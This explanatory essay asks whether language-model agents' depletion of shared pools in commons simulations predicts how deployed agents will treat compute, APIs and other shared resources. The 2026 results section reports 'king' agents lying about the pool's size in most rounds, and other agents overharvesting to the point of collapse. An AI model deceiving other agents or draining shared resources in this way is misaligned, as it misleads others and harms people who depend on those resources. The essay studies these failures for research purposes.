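# What language models' failures in commons games predict about deployed agents sharing real resources

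## The fishery game and the argument built on it

In a commons game, several players draw on one shared resource, and each player's use leaves less for the others. Social scientists have long used such games to study fisheries, pastures and groundwater. Since 2024, researchers have also had language-model agents play them, and groups of these agents have often used up a resource they could have sustained. Companies also deploy agents that share computing capacity, network bandwidth, online services that cap requests, the attention of the people who check their work, and market liquidity (how easily traders can buy or sell without moving the price). How much the games predict about these deployments is an open question.

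A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it observes a situation and chooses actions to pursue a stated goal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the loop as planning, acting and observing the outcome, and does not count a system without one as an agent. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions, such as a file edit or a call to another company's service, and feeds the results back to the model. A coding assistant that runs tests, reads the errors and tries again is an agent in this sense, and so is a model that a researcher repeatedly asks how many fish to catch each month.

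*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a pasture open to all, where each herdsman tries to keep as many cattle as possible. A herdsman who adds an animal gets all the proceeds from it but bears only a small part of the damage from the extra grazing, because everyone who uses the pasture shares that damage. Adding animals is therefore reasonable for each herdsman, but together they ruin the pasture. This can happen without anyone being stupid or malicious, because the harm comes from the aggregate effect of all the users' actions.

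Real communities often prevent overuse of shared resources. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) reported that 33 of the 44 groups of inshore fishers in the case studies her team coded had informal rules about who could fish where and how to restrict the catch. In the laboratory, isolated and anonymous people overused the resource, but letting them talk to one another reduced the overuse.

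### The lake, month by month

The standard fishery game for language models comes from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a simulation platform called GovSim. Five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. At the start of each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and the simulation removes all five catches at once. The agents then learn how much each of them took and can discuss it. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below five tons, the fishery collapses permanently. In the prompt, each agent is a fisherman who earns $1,000 a ton and wants the best income "in the long run over many months". The prompt doesn't specify a final month, although the runs stop after twelve.

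The lake is a stock resource, one whose future supply depends on how much is left now. Piatti and colleagues define its sustainability threshold as the most the group can take in one month without leaving a smaller stock for the next. If the lake holds *h* tons and the group takes *x*, the remaining *h* − *x* tons double. The stock does not shrink as long as 2(*h* − *x*) is at least *h*, so *x* can be at most half of *h*. From a full lake of 100 tons, the group can take 50 tons, or ten each, and the lake will be full again the next month.

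If each agent takes 12 tons, the group catches 60 and leaves 40, which double to 80 by the start of the second month. Catching another 60 leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tons but can take only the remaining 40, which empties the lake. Their total catch is 160 tons, compared with the 600 they would have caught by taking 10 tons each for twelve months. Taking 11 tons each does nearly the same damage, emptying the lake one month later.

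| Catch per agent | Stock, month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Group's catch over twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| 11 tons | 100 | 90 | 70 | 30 | 195 |
| 12 tons | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 160 |

The decline speeds up even though no agent catches more. At 100 tons the threshold is ten tons each, so an agent that takes 12 is over it by two. At 80 tons the threshold is eight each, so the same catch is over by four, and at 40 tons it is over by eight. Early damage is easy to undo. From 80 tons, one month at six tons each refills the lake, because the 50 tons left in the water double to 100.

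The same arithmetic shows why an agent might overfish anyway. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons while the other four keep to ten. The lake then starts the second month at 80 tons, and all five must take only six tons each for it to refill. Over the two months, the overfisher catches 26 tons instead of 20, each of the others catches 16 instead of 20, and the group catches 90 instead of 100. Like Hardin's herdsman, the overfisher keeps all of the extra catch, while the others bear four-fifths of the 20-ton drop in the second month's catch.

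But overfishing benefits an agent only while the others leave enough fish for the stock to recover. If all five take 12 tons a month, each ends the year with 32 tons, compared with 120 if they all show restraint. So an agent that wants the most income over many months has a selfish reason to protect the lake, provided it can see how the group is affecting the stock and can expect the others to hold back too. Because depletion hurts the greedy agents along with everyone else, it can look like a mistake.

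### From the lake to the server

The argument from game to deployment has four steps.

1. Language-model agents deplete the resource in the game.
2. They do so because they fail to foresee the aggregate effect of individually reasonable actions.
3. Computing capacity, APIs (the interfaces through which one program uses another's services), bandwidth, human attention and market liquidity have the same structure as the lake.
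4. Nothing in deployment prevents the outcome.

Reid and colleagues give the plainest version of the argument from commons games to deployed agents. In their example, an organisation gives a team of agents a fixed pool of API credits that resets daily. Each agent uses the service whenever that advances its own task, since none has a reason to save credits. The team uses up the pool well before the reset, and every task stalls, including those of agents that used little. Reid and colleagues group this case with agents drawing on a reservoir or a transmission line, cite GovSim as a demonstration, and call the pattern the tragedy of the commons in digital form.

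The example is hypothetical, and it fits oddly in Reid and colleagues' chapter on agents from different organisations, where no single party controls all the agents. In the example, one organisation owns both the team and the pool. It could give each agent its own allowance on the first bad day, and step 4 would fail.

Other papers extend the worry to resources with many owners. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the GovSim results to companies whose agents use communication networks, web services, roads and natural resources, and warns that such systems may "replicate or even accelerate" the tragedy. In one of its examples, an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user decide later which bookings to cancel. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and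 colleagues, 2026) describes many assistants, each working for a different user, on one API with a rate limit, a cap on how many requests an account may make per period. If too many of them consume aggressively, the service slows down for everybody. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists "competitive resource overreach", in which requests together exceed a shared limit, among fifteen risks of multi-agent systems.

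These researchers agree much more on the danger than on its cause, and they disagree about step 2. The version in the list comes from Piatti and colleagues, who suggest that the models may be unable to "mentally simulate" how greedy actions affect the group over time. As evidence, they added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that if everyone took more than a given amount, the resource would shrink next month. Groups then survived four months longer on average. That fits a failure of foresight, but the sentence also gave the agents the sustainability threshold. This would also have helped an agent that foresaw the danger but could not calculate the threshold or settle on a common quota with the others.

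Reid and colleagues blame the instructions. Unless someone states that the resource must last, an agent may overlook that goal, and even when it is stated, the agent may put its immediate task first. Hammond and colleagues describe rivalry, in which one agent begins to over-exploit and the others increase their own use in response. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, where agents share an energy reserve, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) point to impatience. They calculated how purely self-interested players would use the reserve at a discount factor of 0.95, meaning that the next round counts 95% as much as the present one. Such players sustained the reserve. Only players who cared less about later rounds depleted it, and the models' play resembled theirs. Hardin's incentives alone therefore do not explain the loss in that game.

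What to expect from better models depends on which of these causes is responsible. If the cause is poor foresight, the problem should fade as models improve. But Hammond and colleagues classify the depletion of a common resource as a conflict between agents with different goals, and they note that such failures may get worse as capabilities grow. An agent with better foresight can also predict that the last ton of fish will go to whoever asks first, which gives it a reason to ask early.

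Step 3 often gets too little scrutiny. Unlike fish, the credits in the API example come back every morning however many the team used the day before. A server that accepts a fixed number of requests per minute is also a capacity resource, one that offers a fixed amount per period regardless of earlier use. Too many requests cause congestion, meaning delay or refusal in that period, without necessarily causing depletion, which is a loss of future supply. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues extend their result only to computing capacity and rate-limited infrastructure "whose present use changes later availability", a condition that excludes a good deal of such capacity and infrastructure.

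Proponents of step 4 mostly mean it conditionally. Hammond and colleagues expect trouble "without methods of governing such agents". Reid and colleagues repeat the classical finding that commons can last where users have monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated sanctions, and they recommend prices, rationing and automatic cut-offs. They do not trust voluntary restraint, because an organisation whose agents hold back loses out to competitors whose agents don't.

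Their pessimism about unaided agents has some merit. GovSim's fishermen meet every month and talk, whereas the assistants that Willis and colleagues imagine are anonymous and have no way to make agreements, much like the isolated strangers who overused the resource in Ostrom's laboratory. The industry representatives whom Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 rarely connected their agents to one another on purpose, so agents that share a service may have no way of knowing that the others exist.

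A sceptic has three objections to predicting deployed agents' behaviour from the game. First, the horizon is short, and emptying the lake makes sense for an agent that expects the game to end soon. Second, the payoffs are imaginary, a thousand dollars a ton with no customers or bills behind them, so a model may not treat them as it would treat a real user's task. Third, the outcome depends on the prompt. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that models play differently when a game is framed differently, even if its structure stays the same.

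### What "predict" could mean

Some of the disagreement is about what "predict" means. In the weakest sense, a game predicts a failure by showing that it is possible. A few runs in which the models empty the lake are enough to show that capable models with ordinary instructions can ruin a resource they all depend on, and that nobody should rule this out for deployed agents just because each one behaves well when tested alone. Willis and colleagues claim little more than this. They call their analysis of which strategies spread among users "structural rather than predictive", and ask readers to treat their results as signs of risk.

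Predicting how often the failure occurs requires much more evidence. The usual measure is the survival rate, the share of runs in which the resource lasts to the final round. The best model in the 2024 experiments, GPT-4o, had a survival rate of 53%, which Hammond and colleagues restate as agents depleting the resource in nearly half of all cases. That rate comes from fifteen runs, five in each of three scenarios (a lake, a pasture and a river), and the resource survived in eight. The runs were not a sample from any wider set of cases. Piatti and colleagues chose the number of agents, the growth rule and the wording, and they say that real resources have far more complicated dynamics. There is no basis for applying the 53% rate outside the experiment until someone shows that deployments resemble the runs in the factors that affect survival.

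The games could also predict the mechanism of failure, and a simple model can be useful for this even if its numbers are wrong. Someone who knows why the lake runs out of fish knows what to look for in a deployed system: a supply that shrinks with use, agents that each see their own task and little of the total, and a safe level of use that falls while the agents' demand stays the same. They would also know what to change, which they couldn't learn from a failure rate alone. But this kind of prediction relies more than the others on the middle steps of the argument. The agents must deplete the lake for the reason given in step 2, and the real resource must respond to overuse as the lake does.

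## Which real resources behave like a fishery

Step 3 of the argument groups computing capacity, APIs, bandwidth, human attention and market liquidity with the lake. Whether they belong together depends on how using them in one period affects their supply in the next.

### Two rules for the next period

With *S* for the lake's stock, *x* for the total catch, *g* for the growth factor and *K* for the most fish the lake can hold, the rule of the fishery game is:

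next *S* = min(*K*, *g* × (*S* − *x*))

In GovSim's lake, *K* is 100 tons and *g* is 2. A server with room for *C* requests a minute follows a different rule. If its users send *D* requests in a minute, then:

requests served = min(*D*, *C*)

The next minute, *C* is the same as before, whatever *D* was.

Suppose five agents share a server that handles 50 requests a minute, and each agent sends 12. The server handles 50 of the 60 and refuses ten. If the refused requests disappear, the server will have handled 600 requests after twelve minutes, as many as if each agent had kept to ten. At the lake, the same excess reduces the group's yearly catch by almost three-quarters. Overuse destroys future supply at the lake but not on the server, where holding back a request adds nothing to the next minute's capacity and unused capacity is lost.

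Researchers disagree about whether to call the second kind of resource a commons. In *Reformulating the Commons* (presented in 1998), Ostrom listed mainframe computers and the Internet beside forests and groundwater, because one person's use leaves fewer units for others. She also noted that a fishery can suffer both kinds of harm, since boats can crowd one another within a period and can also destroy the stock. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) uses a narrower definition, which generally excludes resources that arrive as a renewable flow because they are practically impossible to deplete. A server is a commons under Ostrom's definition, but that doesn't imply that use will deplete it.

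Game theorists model the server with a congestion game, in which each player's payoff depends on the total load on the resources that player chooses. *Statics and dynamics of selfish interactions in distributed service systems* (2014) gives network routing and the sharing of bandwidth and radio spectrum as examples. *Controlling Human Utilization of Failure-Prone Systems via Taxes* (2018) describes a commons game in which players divide their wealth between a safe investment and a shared resource that may fail. If the resource could not fail, this game would be equivalent to a congestion game with two parallel routes.

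Congestion can still cause avoidable delays. *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation* (Kishor and Niyogi, 2026) models users who spread their jobs over fast and slow servers. In the model, a server's average response time is 1 divided by its spare capacity. For example, a fast server might handle ten requests a second and a slow one four, while many small users together send six. If they all choose the fast server, requests take 0.25 seconds on average. The idle slow server would take as long, so nobody gains by switching. If one request in six went to the slow server, the overall average would fall to 0.22 seconds, but the requests sent there would take 0.33 seconds, and their senders would have a reason to switch back.

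Kishor and Niyogi prove that the outcome of such selfish choices can be arbitrarily worse than the best possible allocation. They call this a tragedy of the commons and show that penalties for using overloaded servers reduce it under certain conditions. But nothing in their model runs out. A server's response time depends only on its current load, so it recovers once the load falls.

### How a rate limit works

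Many services enforce rate limits with the token-bucket algorithm. The service keeps a counter, called the bucket, that tracks how many permits, called tokens, are available. (These are unrelated to the tokens of text that language models process.) Each request removes a token, and the service adds new ones at a fixed rate up to a maximum. It refuses requests that arrive when the bucket is empty.

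*Request throttling for the Amazon ECS API*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud container service, gives an example of a bucket that holds 50 tokens and refills at 20 a second. An account can send 50 requests in one second and empty the bucket. It can then send 20 a second indefinitely, or wait 2.5 seconds for the bucket to refill.

A token bucket looks a little like a stock, because heavy use in one second leaves fewer tokens for the next. But the refill doesn't depend on what is left:

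next level = min(50, level − requests + 20)

The fish left in the lake multiply, so a lake with no fish stays empty. AWS adds a fixed number of tokens however many are left in the bucket, and it discards any that arrive when the bucket is full. An account therefore gets the most requests the limit allows by emptying the bucket at once and then spending each token as it arrives, and an account that holds back gets fewer.

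Limits with a long reset period are closer to a stock. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the documentation for its API as of December 2026, sets a monthly spending cap of $500 for organisations on the Start tier. An organisation that reaches the cap on the tenth has to wait until the next month to spend more, unless it requests a higher limit. As with Reid and colleagues' daily pool of credits, early spending leaves less for later in the period but doesn't reduce the next period's budget. Agents can waste the money on unimportant work or leave too little for urgent tasks, but the timing of their spending doesn't change the month's total.

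Some limits even reward heavy use. Anthropic limits how quickly an organisation's use of a model may grow by capping it at one step above the organisation's highest recent usage. The cap rises as successful use grows, up to the ordinary rate limit, and falls after a quieter period. An organisation whose agents hold back, as they should at the lake, may have less room for a sudden increase later.

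### One quota each, or one for everybody

Suppose a service allows 100 requests a minute and five agents use it. If each has its own quota of 20, an agent that sends 50 requests has 30 refused and the other four are unaffected. The loss falls only on the agent that caused it, which gives its developer a reason to slow it down. If all five share a single quota of 100, the same agent may get all 50 requests through, leaving 50 for the others. If those four try to send 20 each, 30 of their 80 requests will be refused.

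Model providers give each customer a separate quota, but a customer's own agents share it. Anthropic sets its limits per organisation, and OpenAI sets them per organisation and per project, not per user. AWS's guidance for agent builders, *Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation*, warns that when any one agent exceeds a shared quota, throttling affects them all. At OpenAI, unsuccessful requests also count towards the per-minute limit, so an agent that keeps resending a refused request leaves fewer requests for the other agents.

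The organisation can divide the quota further among workspaces, which are subdivisions of its account. In Anthropic's example, an organisation with 40,000 input tokens a minute limits one workspace to 30,000, which leaves the others 10,000 plus whatever the first doesn't use. Unless someone sets a limit, each workspace may use the organisation's whole allowance.

*HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharing failure inside one organisation. The researchers started eleven coding agents at once on a single API key, and three failed partway through their tasks, after using about 45,000 tokens each. They say that the API could have served all eleven in sequence, and that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented every failure. The failures came from dropped connections and a gateway error, and all the traffic ran through one network proxy, so the bottleneck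 may have been the connection rather than the API quota. In either case, the agents needed a schedule, and reducing their long-run use, as one would to protect a fishery, would not have helped.

### The five resources compared

| Resource | Does it regenerate? | Does use now lower supply later? | Who can refuse a user? | Who pays for overuse? | Can a user see the total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
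| Compute | Yes, fully, as soon as jobs finish | Not unless queues and retries build up | The owner of the machines | Users who wait, and whoever pays the bill | The owner can, but a customer usually can't |
| Bandwidth | Yes, at every moment | Not unless resent data add to the load | The network's operator | Everyone on the crowded link | No, a sender has to infer it from delays and lost data |
| Rate-limited API | Yes, at a fixed rate or on a fixed date | Only until the refill or reset | The provider, and the organisation among its own agents | Agents on the same quota | Its own quota, but not the provider's total load |
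| Human attention | Mostly, with rest | Sometimes, if reviewers tire, lose trust or quit | The reviewer or the employer | The reviewer, and everyone else in the queue | Rarely |
| Market liquidity | Yes, as traders post new offers | Sometimes, if traders withdraw after losses | The exchange or the broker | The trader who moves the price, and those who trade next | Partly, from the offers on display |

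Compute and bandwidth are the clearest examples of capacity resources. A processor that was busy all morning is just as fast in the afternoon, and a network link carries as much data after congestion as before it.

API customers have individual quotas but share the same hardware. Anthropic describes its limits as maximums, not guaranteed minimums, so customers' combined demand could exceed the hardware's capacity even if they all stay within their quotas. OpenAI returns a 429 error when a customer exceeds a limit or increases traffic too quickly, while a 503 error can mean that the model is overloaded. The service reports a customer's remaining quota with its responses, but the first sign of other customers' demand may be an error or a delay.

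Voluntary restraint is harder when users lack information about a resource's condition and each other's use. Ostrom listed reliable, easily obtained indicators of a resource's condition among the attributes that help users organise themselves. GovSim gives its fishermen the size of the stock and each other's catches. A customer's agent calling an API has no information about the server's load or its other users, although the provider has both and can refuse anyone.

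The power to refuse makes step 4 doubtful for most computing services, and that power depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments without a central authority. One organisation can change every agent's behaviour only in the first kind. But the owner of a service on the open internet can still limit its users without authority over their agents, provided the owner can tell the users apart.

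Attention and liquidity are harder to classify because people supply them. Attention renews like capacity in that a reviewer who can check 40 code changes today can usually check another 40 tomorrow. But if agents send 200, most of them poor, the reviewer may start skimming or quit, so today's use can reduce tomorrow's supply. Liquidity also returns when traders post new offers to buy and sell, but a trader who has just lost money to a rush of orders may post fewer. Unlike the fish in the lake, neither resource doubles from what remains, but heavy use of any of the three can reduce the next period's supply.

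### How retries can make a server act like a lake

The capacity rule assumed that refused requests disappear, but client software often sends them again. OpenAI's official libraries, for example, automatically retry many requests that fail because of rate limits or overload.

If an API can serve 100 requests a minute but receives 120 new ones every minute, it refuses 20 in the first minute. Clients retry those a minute later, along with 120 new requests, so the API refuses 40, then 60. After ten minutes, 200 refused requests are waiting to be retried. The server can still serve 100 requests a minute, so if new demand drops to 80, it clears the backlog in ten minutes.

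The outcome changes if refusing a request also takes work, since the server has to receive the request and reply to it. Suppose a refusal takes a fifth as much work as serving a request. If *A* requests arrive and the server serves *s* of them, then *s* + (*A* − *s*)/5 can't exceed 100, so once the server is overloaded, *s* is (500 − *A*)/4. If 120 new requests arrive each minute and every refused request returns a minute later, the rounded numbers are as follows.

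| Minute | Requests arriving | Served | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 95 | 25 |
| 2 | 145 | 89 | 56 |
| 3 | 176 | 81 | 95 |
| 4 | 215 | 71 | 144 |
| 5 | 264 | 59 | 205 |
| 6 | 325 | 44 | 281 |
| 7 | 401 | 25 | 377 |
| 8 | 497 | 1 | 496 |

New demand never exceeds 120 requests a minute, yet by the eighth minute the server does almost nothing except refuse requests. If new demand falls to 80 after three minutes of overload, 95 requests are waiting to return, and the server recovers, although this takes 14 minutes. If it falls after four minutes, 144 are waiting, and the server never recovers. Ten minutes later it serves nobody, even though 80 new requests a minute are well within its original capacity.

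The server recovers only if new demand is below 100 minus a fifth of the returning requests. With 100 requests returning, the limit is 80 a minute, and with 377 returning it is about 25. Similarly, the lake's sustainability threshold falls as the stock shrinks. Here, past overuse lowers present supply, which could not happen under the simple capacity rule.

Engineers call this a metastable failure, an overload that outlasts its cause. The term comes from *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021). *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulated a server that can handle ten requests a second and normally receives five. Each client waits five seconds for an answer and retries up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 for ten minutes, then returned it to five. The server recovered when its queue could hold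 35 requests, but when the queue could hold 150, it stayed overloaded for the remaining half hour of the simulation.

The length of the queue explains the difference. At ten requests a second, the server takes about 15 seconds to work through a full queue of 150. Clients give up and resend their requests long before it answers, so the server spends its time on requests that nobody is waiting for any more, and the service fails. A full queue of 35 takes about 3.5 seconds, so the answers arrive in time.

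Such failures also happen on large commercial services. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 of them at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them, and in over 55% of cases engineers had to throttle, drop or otherwise reduce the load. The researchers found these cases by searching hundreds of public incident reports, so most outages evidently don't follow this pattern. A server in this state also differs from a fished-out lake, because its operators can restore its full capacity by discarding the waiting requests or restarting it.

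### Waiting longer after each refusal

AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish" because a client that retries takes up more of the server's time to improve its own chances. Hardin's herdsman has the same incentive. Retries also multiply when several layers of software each make their own. If a request passes through five layers and each tries three times, the database at the bottom may receive 243 attempts (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3). A language-model agent that repeats a failed call can add another layer to the software's automatic retries.

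The usual remedy is exponential backoff. A client waits, say, one second after the first refusal, two after the second, then four, then eight, usually up to some maximum. Many clients that fail at the same moment and follow the same schedule will also retry at the same moment and overload the server again. So each client adds a random delay, called jitter, to spread the retries out. Jitter is especially important for agents that use the same software and the same default delays.

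Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, modelled a server that handles 35 requests per time step, with a normal load of 30 and a retry every four steps. After a long enough surge, the backlog grew without end. The researchers report that exponential backoff eliminates the failure, but they more strongly recommend having the server handle first attempts before retries, because this avoids backoff's extra waiting. It also requires no restraint from the clients.

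Backoff also has a limit, which Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, describes in *What is Backoff For?* (2022). It postpones work, which is enough to get through a short spike, but in a long overload it helps only if it reduces the total amount of work. A client that waits for each answer before sending its next request sends fewer requests when it backs off. Backoff doesn't reduce the load from a million independent visitors to a website, because new visitors arrive without knowing that others have backed off. If 120 new requests keep arriving every minute and only 100 can be served, no schedule of delays can clear the excess.

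A single coding agent mostly belongs in Brooker's first group, because it needs the result of each step to plan the next. A program that starts a new agent for every incoming email belongs in the second, no matter how long each agent waits between requests. In both cases ordinary code usually decides when to retry, and the language model may never receive the refusal. The same model's behavior in a fishing game is therefore of little use for predicting what that code will do.

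### Fishery or congestion game

A resource behaves like a fishery when its next supply grows from what users leave behind. None of the five resources fits this model completely. Attention and liquidity come closest, when overuse drives away the people who supply them, and a server fits while a retry storm lasts. These cases also meet the condition Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set for their result, that present use changes later availability. A monthly budget meets that condition too, but only until it resets, and the unspent part doesn't grow.

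A congestion game is a better model than a fishery for compute, bandwidth and API quotas in ordinary operation, because there is no stock to protect. A patient selfish agent has a reason to limit its catch from a lake, but it will send as many requests to a server as an impatient one unless other users would retaliate. Piatti and colleagues suggest that a failure of foresight causes overfishing, but this can't explain ordinary congestion. A model that learned to preserve the lake might therefore still crowd the server. To avoid that, it would have to predict how many other agents are about to send requests in the same minute, and some agents would have to choose differently from the rest.

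## What the fishery simulations found from 2024 to 2026

Step 1 of the argument claims only that agents deplete the lake. In 2024, nearly every model tested did so. By 2026, some models did in some versions of the game, but the versions differ so much that their scores can't be treated as a single series.

### The 2024 results

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models in self-play, meaning that all five agents in a group ran on the same model. The agents played fishermen sharing a lake, shepherds sharing a pasture, or factory owners whose production polluted a river, and the arithmetic was the same in all three scenarios.

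GPT-4o did best, with eight successful runs out of fifteen (53.3%). Claude 3 Opus had seven, GPT-4-turbo six, Qwen-110B three and GPT-4 one. The other eight models in the main results had no successful runs, with average survival times of 1.0 to 1.8 months. Most of those groups destroyed the resource at the first harvest, before the agents had communicated.

Even the better results were fragile. When the agents could not communicate, the four best models overused the resource by 22% more, and adding a greedy newcomer cut GPT-4o's survival rate to 33%. Models also did better with the lake than with the pasture or the river, although the arithmetic was identical in all three stories. Piatti and colleagues suggest this may be because the lake has only one quantity to track, while the pasture has both sheep and grass. GPT-4o's 53.3% survival rate is an average over all three stories.

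### The evidence for poor foresight

To find out why groups failed, Piatti and colleagues gave the models four tests of 150 problems each and compared the scores with survival times in the game. In the table, R² is the share of the between-model variation in survival time that a test's scores account for.

| Test | What the model had to do | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation dynamics | Answer basic questions about how the game works | 0.69 |
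| Sustainable action | Choose a harvest alone, without a group discussion | 0.92 |
| Threshold, with an assumption | Calculate the sustainability threshold when told that everyone harvests equally | 0.76 |
| Threshold, with beliefs | Calculate it after forming a belief about the others' harvests | 0.82 |

On the test of sustainable action, no model chose a sustainable harvest more than 30% of the time. Models that were better at working out the threshold from their own beliefs about the other agents also lasted longer. Partly because of these results, the researchers blamed the failures on poor foresight.

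The correlations are strong, but they compare whole models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4o. A stronger model tends to be better at arithmetic, following long instructions, keeping to an agreement and recalling what people have written about overfishing. Any of these abilities could explain why the fishery survives longer, even if foresight had no effect. A vocabulary test might have ranked the models in much the same order. More than half of the models kept the fishery going for about one month, so the correlations depend heavily on the few that kept it going longer.

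The test whose scores best fit the results of the game is also the one most like the game. Models that choose modest harvests when acting alone tend to do the same in a group, which is hardly surprising and doesn't explain why they choose them. To establish whether foresight is the cause, an experimenter would have to change a model's foresight without changing its other abilities.

### What the reproduction changed

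*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the lake version with three runs per model. The models that both studies tested passed or failed as before. GPT-4-turbo's agents each took ten tons every month, the best possible result. GPT-4o's agents caught only 59% of what they could have, but they also kept the fish stock from collapsing in every run, so GPT-4o's failures in 2024 probably came mostly from the pasture and the river. DeepSeek-V3, which the original study had not included, did almost as well as GPT-4-turbo.

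Five GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake in the first month by each taking 20 tons, an equal share of all the fish. They may have overlooked the regrowth, or they may have expected the others to leave nothing. Mixed groups give some evidence about why. When Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished in the first month but cut its catch after the others proposed a limit of ten tons, and the fish lasted all year. With four GPT-4o-mini agents and one DeepSeek-V3 agent, the fish were gone within a month or two, usually before any agent could propose a limit.

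GPT-4o-mini could keep to a sustainable catch once another agent had named one. Curvo and colleagues think the weaker models' fisheries collapsed so early mainly because the agents harvest once before they can talk. The early collapses are partly a result of this schedule, and a meeting before the first harvest might have prevented some of them.

The researchers also tested an inverted "trash" version of the game, in which housemates spend time removing rubbish that would otherwise make the house unlivable. They describe it as mathematically equivalent to the fishery. Eight of the eleven models tested kept the house livable in every run, whereas only three of the same eleven had sustained the lake. GPT-4o-mini survived one month in the fishery and twelve in the trash version.

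Curvo and colleagues suggest loss aversion, a tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and note that the agents sometimes discussed a rota, as people do with household chores. Another possible explanation is a habit of choosing large numbers, which empties the lake but cleans the house. A model with this habit would fail the fishing game and pass the cleaning game without foreseeing the outcome of either.

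### Equal agents, bosses and kings

By 2026, several models could sustain a shared pool without communicating. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) introduced SovSim, a game in which four agents share a pool of $120. In each of twelve rounds, each agent takes up to $30, in units of $3, and the remainder then doubles, up to a limit of $120. The agents can together take $60 a round from a full pool, or $15 each, without shrinking it. They can't communicate, but their prompt includes a history of earlier rounds and the number of rounds left.

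Borah then made the agents unequal. A "boss" chooses after seeing what the other three have taken. A "king" does the same but has no $30 cap, so it may take everything that remains. In the last version, only the king sees the true size of the pool, and the others know only what the king announces. The table shows the percentage of five runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
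|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of these six models, only o4-mini had trouble sustaining the pool among equals, and only GPT-4o reliably sustained it under a king. Gemini-3.1-Flash, one of five other models in the study, also sustained it in every run with a king. Kings who could announce the pool's size gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, usually too low, which would encourage the others to take less. Across all eleven models, average survival was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie.

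Poor foresight doesn't explain these collapses well. Borah tested six of the models on the skills the game requires, and all six were nearly perfect at calculating the next round's pool. They also chose the sustainable strategy over immediate maximum extraction in 92% to 96% of problems about long-run payoffs. GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable amount in all 50 test problems, yet in a group with a king it destroyed the pool in the first round. Under unequal power, survival was far more closely related to how much the dominant agent took than to test scores.

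The other agents also overfished more under a king. GPT-5's agents took more than their sustainable share in 8% of their choices when all were equals, but subordinate agents did so in 64%. Borah describes much of their reasoning as the defeatist view that holding back is futile if the king can take whatever they leave. On that reading, they foresaw the depletion and took more because of it, which is nearly the opposite of step 2.

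In games among equals, Llama-3.3-70B's groups also showed signs of calculation at the end of the game. They exceeded their sustainable share in one of twelve rounds and earned 920 points, exactly what four agents would earn by taking $15 each for eleven rounds and emptying the pool in the twelfth, when there was no later round to save it for.

### The lake with a minimum catch

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) returns to the original five-agent lake. In its game, GovSim-SelfGovern, each agent needs seven tons of fish a round. An agent that catches less than that draws on its savings, and if those run out it leaves the game permanently. The five agents need 35 tons a round and a full lake can supply 50, so everyone can survive.

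Each model had ten runs. In five of them the agents could only fish and talk. In the other five they could also write rules, such as a cap on each agent's catch, as short computer programs and vote on them. The game enforced the rules that passed.

| Model | Lake lasted with at least one agent left, no rules (%) | Lake lasted and nobody starved, no rules (%) | Lake lasted and nobody starved, with rules (%) |
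|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80 | 60 | 100 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Step 1 still holds for Claude Haiku 4.5 when it has no rules. Its groups caught more fish than the lake could replace in every round, and the stock collapsed after 2.6 rounds on average. With rules, the same model's groups preserved the stock and kept all their members in four of five runs. The rule-writing prompt also explained how the fish reproduce, so the binding limits may not fully explain the improvement. Still, Haiku's agents could evidently find a workable limit, and without rules they had no way to enforce one.

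Mistral Large 3 failed in the opposite direction. Its agents never exceeded the sustainable catch and the lake always lasted, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents survived. The others starved, even though the lake could have fed all five. A survival rate based only on whether the lake lasted would count these runs as successes.

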